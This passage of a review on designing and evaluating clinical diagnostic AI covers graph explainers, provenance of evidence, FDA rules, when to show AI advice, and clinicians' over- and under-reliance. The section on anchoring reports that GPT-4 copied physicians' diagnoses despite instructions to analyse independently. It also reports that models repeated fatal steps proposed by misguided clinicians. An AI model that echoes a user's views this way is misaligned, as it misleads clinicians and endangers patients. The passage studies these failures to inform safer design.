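DiagLink builds its paths by looking up edges. A graph neural network produces no such path, because every nearby edge contributes a little to its final number. Developers therefore run a second program to find the few edges that the prediction mostly depends on.

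GraphMask, one such program, learns a gate for every edge. An open gate lets the neighbour's message through. A closed gate replaces the message with a stand-in value, which the program also learns. Training closes as many gates as possible while holding the prediction near its original value:

minimise the number of open gates, subject to (masked prediction − original prediction)² ≤ β

where the designers choose the tolerance β.

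In the patient-similarity graph, the breathless man's score rose from 0.4 to 0.5 after one round with neighbours at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If the stand-in value is 0.5 and the designers tolerate a change of 0.01, GraphMask can close four of the five gates and keep only the neighbour at 0.9. The neighbours' average becomes (0.9 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.58, and the man's new score is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.58 = 0.49 instead of 0.5.

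The GP would see one similar patient with badly scarred lungs. That edge reproduces the prediction, so the explanation is faithful by the program's own standard. But a short explanation like this can be accurate about the prediction and still omit evidence against it, in this case the neighbour at 0.2, whose lungs were nearly clear.

In a knowledge graph, a program can join the surviving edges into paths. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes a model called TxGNN that does this. TxGNN predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease, so the evidence on it concerns drug repurposing, not diagnosis. One of its paths runs from a rare disorder of water balance to a gene, then to heart failure, a second gene and finally the drug amyl nitrite.

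Huang and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depended on the edges that the mask kept. With the whole graph, the model scored 0.890 on a measure of how well it ranked true drug–disease pairs above false ones, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.886 with only the 14.9% of edges that the mask rated important, and 0.628 with only the other 85.1%. This is good evidence that the selected edges matter to the model, but it doesn't show whether they are medically correct.

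Twelve people then judged 16 drug–disease predictions, 12 of which were correct. Five of the participants were practising physicians, five were clinical researchers and two were medical students who had worked as pharmacists. They saw the graph paths for some predictions, and only the drug and a confidence score for others. With the paths, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, and they took longer over each decision. Eleven of the 12 found the predictions and explanations valuable.

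The accuracy result is hard to interpret. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time. If accuracy rose by 46%, it can't have started much above 68%, so without the paths participants did worse than they would have by always agreeing. The paths may have helped them tell good predictions from bad ones, or may equally have made them more willing to agree, which was usually right in this study. The figure combines all 192 judgements, so it can't separate these two effects. A diagnostic version of the study should report results for correct and wrong predictions separately.

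Huang and colleagues had earlier compared three ways of drawing the explanations, and users preferred paths. Habibi and colleagues summarise the findings on DrugExplorer, a drug-repurposing tool that also uses GraphMask. Its users wanted more specific detail, and the simplified summaries did not fit the way they normally reasoned.

Paths are of little use for a tissue graph, whose edges record only distance. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) apply the mask to the nuclei instead, and highlight the ones that drive a breast cancer prediction. They object to judging an explanation mainly by whether it reproduces the model's output, since some explanation programs are built to do that. Instead, they measure features of the highlighted nuclei, such as their size and the roughness of their outline. If the program has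 picked meaningful nuclei, these measurements should differ between types of cancer in the way pathologists expect.

### When the explanation comes after the answer

DiagLink writes the reasoning in its right-hand column after it has chosen the three diagnoses. The language model receives a disease, the patient's history and some relevant edges, and writes an argument for that disease. It would presumably write a fluent argument for a wrong disease too. A developer could test how much the ranking depends on the displayed edges by deleting them, running the ranking again and checking whether the order changes.

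Clinicians' approval cannot replace such a test. In *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict whether a patient would have a given disease at the next hospital visit. To make the training explanations, they gave a larger model the patient's codes, paths from PrimeKG and the correct answer, and told it to reason as if it did not know the answer. They kept only the explanations that reached the correct answer. On 115 cases, a medical professor and an MD/PhD student compared the trained model's explanations with those of the same model before training. They preferred the trained model's for clarity, relevance and correctness in 95% to 98% of judgements.

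The raters could see what had happened to each patient. The untrained model was right in 47% of test predictions and the trained one in about 85%, so many raters may have chosen an explanation because it reached the right answer. Their preference is evidence that the new text was better to read, but it doesn't show that the text described how the model reached its prediction. The training method gives some reason to doubt that it did, because the model learned to build arguments towards a known conclusion.

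For a GP with one patient, whether the path shown produced the ranking may matter less than it seems. If every link in the path is true and relevant, the path is a reason to consider the disease either way. The path's faithfulness to the model matters more to the people who maintain the tool, because a specialist who corrects an edge that the model ignores won't change the rankings and probably won't find out.

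### Where each edge came from

A clinician can check an unfamiliar link in a graph only by following it to a source. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) built a graph of six rare neuromuscular diseases in which edges cite papers by their identifiers in PubMed, the medical literature database. A language model writes its answer from the relevant edges.

For comparison, the researchers gave general language models the same 36 clinical scenarios and had them answer from memory. Four models that were not asked for sources gave no relevant paper identifiers. When asked for citations, the best model gave 577 identifiers, but only 15% led to relevant papers. Another 79% led to real papers in unrelated fields, an error that is easy to miss because a quick check finds that the paper exists. All 203 identifiers cited by the graph-based system belonged to real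 papers in the right field.

A relevant paper may still not support the sentence that cites it. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts cited for them, and it found direct support for 53%. For nearly all the rest, the abstract covered the subject but did not state the claim, and two abstracts contradicted it. The paper's headline figure of 99% agreement counts every claim that the abstract did not contradict. Some of the unsupported claims may have had support in the full text, but a GP with ten minutes will read the abstract at most.

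The paper also concludes that traceable answers require a graph and not just access to documents, but its comparison shows only that a system must receive each fact together with its identifier. The system without a graph cited nothing verifiable because the researchers gave it much the same sources as plain text, without the identifiers. A graph edge is a convenient place to store an identifier, but a labelled paragraph might work as well. Models can also find sources by searching the literature while they work. DeepRare, a rare-disease system that does this, had 95% reference accuracy in physicians' ratings, though its searches can return different papers each time.

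Three neurologists, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated the graph-based answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability on a five-point scale. Ratings for safety and completeness did not differ significantly. The smallest gain came from a trainee, who gave lower ratings to answers that cited facts specialists know by heart. GPs may find the graph-based answers more useful because they rarely see these diseases.

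The screen should also show how strong the evidence is. Of the edges that the system retrieved, 89% rested on one source that one model had read, and only 2% had confirmation from both a curated reference and separate literature. The researchers also planted 15 false statements in the evidence. The language model kept to the correct facts in 12 cases, hedged in one and repeated the error in two. One of the repeated errors was a claim that corticosteroids harm patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for whom they are standard treatment. A clinician could trace each false statement to its source, but only by opening the citation.

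### Language models as stand-in users

Clinicians' time is expensive, and some developers now use a language model to simulate the user. *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge-graph tool for traditional Chinese medicine that was tested this way. One model simulated the patient in 30 cases, and another scored the consultations from the patient's point of view, with and without the graph. The paper reports that displaying the graph increased trust, with a very large effect size of 1.82, but no people rated the consultations.

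The scores were modest, at 2.97 out of 5 with the graph and 2.22 without. More importantly, a language model's score isn't evidence of human trust. Unlike a clinician, a model can't tire of a crowded graph or skip a panel because a patient is waiting. The paper lists the lack of a user study among its limitations, but its conclusion still claims substantial improvements in trust.

Ahmed and colleagues asked three language models to rate how verifiable the neuromuscular answers were. The models gave the graph-based answers 4.59 out of 5 and the answers with no traceable sources 4.34, so they were rating how well-referenced the text looked. When the researchers supplied a report on which citations were real, the score for the untraceable answers fell to 1.38, while the score for the graph-based answers barely changed. Even with that report, the models' ratings of safety for non-specialists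 showed no meaningful agreement with the neurologists' ratings. A language model can therefore screen for faults that somebody has already documented, but finding out whether physicians understand a display requires asking physicians.

### Decision graphs made from guidelines

Some diagnostic questions already have a written procedure that a program can follow, so the path shown to the clinician can be the one that produced the answer. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Radiology Guideline-Derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, used a language model to turn three radiology guidelines into graphs. The nodes hold clinical states and yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a cyst is under 10 cm across. The edges hold rules that combine the conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A fast model answers each yes-or-no question from the written report, and an ordinary program applies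 the rules. The log of questions and answers shows how the program reached its recommendation.

On 347 written cases of kidney cysts, ovarian masses and thyroid nodules, the fast model chose the right category or action in 57.3% of cases alone and 90.8% with the graph. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 80.1% when it could look up guideline passages. The researchers derived some of the reference answers by applying the guidelines themselves, so the result measures how well the system follows a guideline, which may not reflect how well patients would fare.

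A radiologist could find the errors by checking the log. In 11 thyroid cases, the model read "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", a different term that leads to a higher-risk branch. The log would show the wrong answer to that question. No clinicians tried the system, so it is not known whether they would check. The graph can also contain errors, since the guidelines supported only 266 of the 276 extracted rules. The other ten would need correcting before use.

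This approach suits questions with fixed criteria, such as what to do about a nodule on the breathless patient's scan. But the choice between idiopathic and drug-induced scarring depends on the patient's history, which no list of thresholds covers.

### The US rule on reviewable recommendations

In the United States, whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation affects how the software is regulated. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and support or give recommendations to health professionals, but it must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional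 does not rely primarily on them.

The law exempts a tool from FDA device oversight only if its reasoning can be independently reviewed, so Ahmed and colleagues overstate the FDA's guidance when they describe it as mandating independent verification. A tool whose reasoning nobody can review may still reach patients, but as a device under FDA oversight. Software that builds its graph from a tissue slide, a CT scan or an ECG analyses images or signals, so it falls outside the exemption however clearly its reasoning is explained.

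For a tool like DiagLink, the practical question is what counts as the basis. A physician can review medical facts with sources, but not the 0-to-10 rating that a language model gives each disease, which determines the order of the list. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA advised developers to describe the method and data in plain language and to point out missing or unusual inputs. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers should work from the current version. For the woman with the forgotten antibiotic, following the advice about missing inputs could have meant a line at the top of the screen saying "takes a nightly antibiotic, name unknown, not used in this ranking", which would have given her physician a reason to call the pharmacy.

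## Choosing when the AI gives its opinion

A GP who reads the AI's suggestion of "idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis" before listening to the patient's chest may examine him differently from one who reads it afterwards. Designers have roughly five options for when to show the suggestion.

| Order | What happens with the breathless man | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The GP reads the list before forming a view | It can suggest a disease she would not have considered, while she can still ask about it | She may stop looking once a plausible answer is in front of her |
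| Both at once | The list sits beside the record while she works | It adds no step | She may neglect facts that the tool never received |
| Clinician first | She records a diagnosis, then the list appears | She forms her own opinion, and the software can record what the advice changed | It takes time, and she may not want to reopen a settled question |
| Only on disagreement | The list appears only if it conflicts with her diagnosis | It interrupts her less often | It gives no help when she and the tool make the same mistake |
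| Triage | The tool sorts patients, and she gives some of them more attention | It saves effort on easy cases | A patient sorted wrongly gets less scrutiny |

The evidence on these choices comes from language models and image readers, except for Zhou and colleagues' test of a delayed version of DiagLink, which was too small to be conclusive.

### The Everett trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of working with an AI among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The AI was GPT-4 with a long set of custom instructions. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

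In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. In both groups, the system could produce a summary that compared the physician's analysis with the AI's and criticised each diagnosis. Graders who did not know the source of the answers scored them out of 19, based on the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

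| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The last figure comes from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 90%, and the median was 89.5%. Whichever figure is used, the trial shows augmentation but not complementarity, because neither group of physicians outperformed the AI alone.

The 75% comes from the AI-second physicians' own first answers, not from a separate control group, so their seven-point gain includes any improvement they would have made by reviewing the case again without AI.

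The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first physicians scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026). Those answers would affect a patient soonest, but they were a secondary outcome, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as a source of hypotheses.

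The advice also lowered some scores. In the AI-second group, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Most of the falls were of one point on a four-point scale. Nobody can calculate a matching figure for the AI-first group, because those physicians did not record their own answers before seeing the AI's. A hospital that wants to know how often its tool makes decisions worse therefore has reason to ask clinicians for their answers first, at least for a sample of patients.

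Cases took slightly longer on average when the AI gave its opinion second (688 seconds) than when it gave its opinion first (631 seconds), but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six AI-second physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The custom instructions told GPT-4 to complete its own analysis before it considered the physician's answers. The transcripts made the researchers doubt that it had. They randomly selected 58 encounters from two of the six cases, 29 from each group, and checked how many of each physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list.

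The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, where it had been given the physician's answers, and in 3% of the AI-first cases, where it had not. The 3% roughly indicates how often the lists would match anyway, so most of the overlap in the AI-second group looks like copying. For next steps, the lists overlapped completely in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

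A language model computes each word from all the text in its input, so a passage it is told to disregard still enters the calculation. Everett and colleagues also point to training that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like agreement.

Suppose the GP suspects heart failure, asthma and bronchitis, types them in, and gets the same three back. She will probably feel more confident, although she has received almost no new evidence.

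The copying also makes the two orders harder to compare. The AI-first physicians received an independent opinion, while many of the AI-second physicians received an edited version of their own. The advantage of AI first on final diagnosis and next steps may come from that difference rather than from when the physicians read the advice.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale, testing 21 configurations of eight language models, the newest from late 2025, on 61 published cases. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. In one version the clinician was an expert whose list of diagnoses included the right one, and in the other the list left it out.

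After seeing the expert's reasoning, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. This gain overstates their usefulness, because a model could improve by copying the expert's list, which would teach the expert nothing. After seeing the misguided reasoning, they included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's was essentially unchanged.

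The misguided clinician also proposed harmful next steps, which physicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. Gemini 3 Pro, on its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged over all the models. The same filter kept 73% of an expert's helpful steps.
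- Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.
- Giving GPT-5 more time to reason shrank its loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. The same change made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model that resists persuasion can also reject a clinician's correct arguments. When a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o dropped a correct one 97% of the time. The GPT-5 versions with extended reasoning did so 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right answer, they accepted it in only about a quarter of cases.

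A simpler protection is to keep the clinician's answer away from the model until the model has committed itself. The order in which the software computes need not be the order in which the GP reads:

1. The software sends the model the findings only, and stores the list that comes back.
2. The GP records her own leading diagnosis without seeing that list.
3. The screen shows both.
4. A separate request, which now contains both lists, produces the comparison.

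Lopez and colleagues suggest training clinicians to ask the model before they share their own reasoning. Having the software enforce that order seems safer, because six of the 43 physicians in Everett's AI-second group departed from a much simpler routine, even with a facilitator on hand.

The GP's opinion may also reach the model through the referral text. A referral that reads "breathless, probably heart failure" contains the diagnosis, so the developers would have to remove that phrase as well. Graph-based tools can have the same problem. DR.KNOWS retrieves the part of the graph around the clinician's assessment, so a note that mentions heart failure would lead it to paths about heart failure. This is less likely with DiagLink, because it builds the history from its own conversation with the patient.

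### When the clinician anchors on the AI

An older experiment found the opposite tendency. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and the other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's.

The AI gave each finding a confidence score and raised a red flag at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked a finding as present 20% of the time when the score was just below the threshold and 48% of the time when it was just above. For those who gave their own answer before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%. The X-ray evidence is presumably much the same on either side of the threshold, so the flag itself influenced the radiologists, and it did so more when they saw it from the start.

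Whether that is harmful depends on how often the AI is right. On the findings that experts usually agree about, accuracy was as follows.

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist first | 94% | 66% |

Showing the AI's opinion at once raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. At those rates, the two designs would be equally accurate if the AI were right two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. However, the differences are small relative to their margins of error, and the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which a clinic would not do. It still explains why anchoring on a good model can raise average accuracy while making the model's errors harder to catch.

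The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's opinion rarely changed their answers afterward. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. The physicians in Everett's study who saw the AI's opinion second revised their answers far more readily, perhaps because they received written arguments about a few diagnoses, whereas the radiologists got a score for each of 33 findings.

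Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the pull on a numerical judgement. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in image patches, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. A standard measure in this kind of research is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. By a related calculation, the experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when they were short of time. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which GPs judging cancer risk gave an AI a weight of about 0.54.

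When two independent opinions are equally good, it is reasonable to give each a weight of 0.5, so experts can move towards the AI's opinion without being biased. The heavier weight they gave it under time pressure may also have been partly sensible, since hurry made their unaided estimates worse. Their bias was to give wrong advice the same weight as right advice.

Two other studies support letting the clinician think first. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who received advice after making an initial diagnosis, alongside the clinical information, or not at all. Physicians were most accurate when the advice came after their diagnosis and least accurate without advice. They thought aloud as they worked, and those who made their own diagnosis first went through the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

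*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an INSEAD working paper, gave radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's prediction and with or without the patient's history, which is where the breathless man's amiodarone would appear. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it should matter most. With the AI, the radiologists made larger errors in combining the information in those same cases. It is rational to rely somewhat less on the history once the image reading improves, but the radiologists discounted it about 2.6 times as much as a well-calibrated reader would have.

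The results for PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, point the other way. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed alone and then revised after seeing PULSE's answer, while three other specialists and three residents had its answer from the start. The first diagnosis was right in 48% to 56% of cases for those who answered first, and in 45% to 62% for the others. The physicians who answered first ended up agreeing with PULSE more closely. The groups were tiny and contained different people, so this is weak evidence about order, but it suggests that a provisional answer does not guarantee independence, because a doctor may abandon it.

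Timing also matters to patients. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports two vignette experiments. In the second, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician had formed an independent opinion before looking at the AI's output.

The most defensible default is for the GP to name one leading diagnosis before seeing a list that the software computed without using that diagnosis. Naming one diagnosis takes a few seconds, much less than the full written answer Everett's physicians had to give. The case for showing the AI's opinion first is stronger when the clinician is inexperienced and the model is clearly better. In emergencies, clinicians may decide before the AI can advise them. In the simulated trauma cases in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians made about half of their initial decisions before the examination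 findings appeared, so any advice based on those findings would have come after those decisions.

### Showing advice only on disagreement

A GP who sees 30 patients a day may not want the AI's opinion on each of them, so some tools appear only when something looks wrong. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a language model called AI Consult in its electronic record. OpenAI, its partner, describes the tool as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error (quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*, 2025). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports on a randomised trial of the tool with more than 9,600 patients in 16 clinics. Clinicians' decisions improved, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. The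 trial compared the tool with no tool, so it can't show whether this timing works better than another.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* did compare timings, though the task was to judge whether faces matched. People followed the advice less when they saw it only after giving an answer that it contradicted. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, but also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who received advice in the usual way.

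An AI that gives its opinion only when it disagrees with the clinician also has to overcome distrust. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI to detect bleeding in the skull, 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them and 3% when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. If the tool appears only when it disagrees, users see it only in the situation where 3% trusted it, and they never see the many cases where it agreed with them and was right.

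An AI that alerts the GP only when it disagrees with her must reach its diagnosis independently. A model that copies her diagnosis will seldom disagree with it, and she will take the absence of an alert as approval. Developers of a graph-based tool must also define what counts as disagreement. If the GP writes "interstitial lung disease" and the graph ranks idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis first, she has named the broader group that includes it, and an alert would only annoy her.

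### Telling physicians who is responsible

A disagreement between the physician and the AI is also a natural time to remind the physician who is responsible for the decision. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested such a reminder on 96 hospital physicians, 24 in each of four groups. For each of ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, the physicians gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it. They then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of GPT-5.2, a language model, and could revise their own answer if the two differed. Only the statements about responsibility varied between groups.

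| Group | Who is responsible | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | The physician | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | The physician and the AI's developers share it | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | A reminder of accountability appears when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was significantly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.004). Telling physicians that they carried all the responsibility made no measurable difference. Sharing it equally may have reduced accuracy (p = 0.07), and it clearly made physicians' confidence match their results less closely. Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility check less carefully, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

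Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The equal and dynamic groups started with similar accuracy, saw advice from the same model and did not differ significantly in how often they revised, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. Either one group chose its revisions far better or chance explains part of the difference, which is quite possible with 24 people per group. The dynamic group's confidence gap of 0.040 is also implausibly small if Liu and Wu calculated it case by case, as their definition implies. Physicians would have had to be almost certain of their right answers and almost certain that their wrong answers were wrong. The figure makes more sense as the difference between average confidence and average accuracy.

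A reminder shown when the doctor and the AI disagree takes up only one line on the screen, so it is worth testing in a real clinic, where the main risk is that doctors stop reading it after a month. The version that says the doctor and the developer share responsibility equally is harder to justify, because a sentence on a screen does not transfer legal liability, and a hospital should not tell its doctors that the developer shares the blame unless that is true.

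### Letting the AI sort the cases

In triage, the AI decides how much human attention a case gets. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) make the strongest argument for triage. In their experiment, 227 radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers calculated that, unless somebody could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

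German breast screening uses a milder version, in which radiologists still read the images. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged some examinations as normal and raised a safety-net alert on others. Radiologists spent less time on the examinations tagged normal. They also rejected some of the alerts, and finding out whether they missed any cancers in those cases takes two to three years of follow-up.

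Breast screening suits triage because every woman has the same examination and the question has a yes-or-no answer. A graph model that reads lung scans could order a hospital's queue in the same way. Triage suits a GP's breathless patients less well because their records are incomplete in different ways. A man whose drug list omits amiodarone, for example, could be sorted as low priority because of the omission. In German screening, two radiologists read each examination, but a GP usually works alone, so there might be nobody else to notice if the tool wrongly sorted a patient as low-risk.

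## Helping clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice

A GP who works alone is the only check on her diagnostic tool, which may be the only check on her. When they disagree, she has to choose without knowing which is right. She may follow wrong advice that her own evidence should have led her to reject (automation bias) or dismiss advice that would have corrected her (under-use). Many remedies reduce one of these errors and increase the other, so a design team has to measure both. The evidence again comes mostly from studies of image readers, language models and simulated AIs.

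### Two rates instead of one accuracy score

The usual measures come from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. In plain words:

acceptance rate = wrong answers the clinician corrected after right advice / all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right

resistance rate = right answers the clinician kept despite wrong advice / all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong

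Many papers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both require the clinician's answer from before the advice appeared.

Take 100 invented patients.

| Before the advice | Patients | Correct after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and AI both right | 69 | 69 |
| Only the clinician right | 6 | 4 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 12 |
| Neither right | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

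Alone, the clinician gets 75 cases right and the AI gets 90. Together they get 85. The clinician accepts 12 of the AI's 21 corrections, an acceptance rate of 57%, and keeps the right answer in 4 of the 6 cases where the AI wrongly disagrees, a resistance rate of 67%. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would get 96 right.

To beat the AI alone, the clinician's accepted corrections and defended answers must total more than 21 per 100 patients, and here they total 16. Raising the acceptance rate by ten points would add about two correct diagnoses per 100 patients. Raising the resistance rate by ten points would add fewer than one, because the clinician is rarely right when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of resistance. Resistance still matters because a patient whose doctor gives up a correct diagnosis is worse off because of the tool.

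Neither rate means much on its own. Someone who always obeys the AI has an acceptance rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%. Someone who ignores it has the reverse, and someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement has about 50% for each. The rates add up to 100% in all three cases, so a higher total, such as the invented clinician's 124%, is a sign that the person can tell right advice from wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines appropriate reliance as having this ability and acting on it.

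Agreement with the AI is a much worse measure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people's first answer already matched the AI's in 89% of the cases where the AI was right, so most of the agreement in those cases did not come from the advice.

The resistance rate is also hard to estimate in ordinary use. The invented clinic has only six cases for estimating it, and four successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96%. Researchers get around this by deliberately adding errors to the advice.

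### What happens when the AI is wrong on purpose

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an early large trial of this kind, published in JAMA in 2023. Researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of sudden respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a deliberately biased model's. At those rates, AI would improve a hospital's overall diagnostic accuracy only if the model behaved normally for more than about four in five patients.

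Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received sound suggestions and the other suggestions with serious planted errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

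In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians notice a bad tool after seeing how its patients fare. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. A label, supposedly from an AI, described each patient as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

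| Experiment | Measure | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug helps both groups equally | Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| | Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Drug helps nobody | Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| | Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 0) | 68 | 47 |

The physicians' own treatment choices distorted what they saw. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Because physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, against 48% of the other, and the label would have seemed correct to anyone who compared the groups without allowing for treatment. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the groups fared the same. Vinas and colleagues suggest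 that the physicians there experienced a familiar illusion, in which a treatment appears effective because people give it often and the illness often gets better.

The physicians have a reasonable defence. They knew nothing about the disease, had no information except the label, and were not told whether the AI had passed any tests. Their profession also teaches people to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, but sixty outcomes should have given them one. Neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was made a measurable difference in the first experiment, the only one that included these questions.

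Clinicians get far less feedback in real clinics. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. If the GP follows a wrong suggestion of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and the breathless man moves to another practice, she will not hear about the mistake.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

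Explanations, which developers often offer as the safeguard against errors like these, can persuade clinicians to accept wrong advice as well as correct advice.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each, with five drugs to choose from. The students put probabilities on the options, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and then revised. Some also saw the model's reasons. The recommendation was right 73% of the time. Seeing the reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points in those cases and lowered it by 4.9 points in the rest, and it made students more confident in both.

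By those figures, explanations raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, so a developer who looks only at the average will nearly always want them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), on AI that combines several kinds of data, reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that was not significant.

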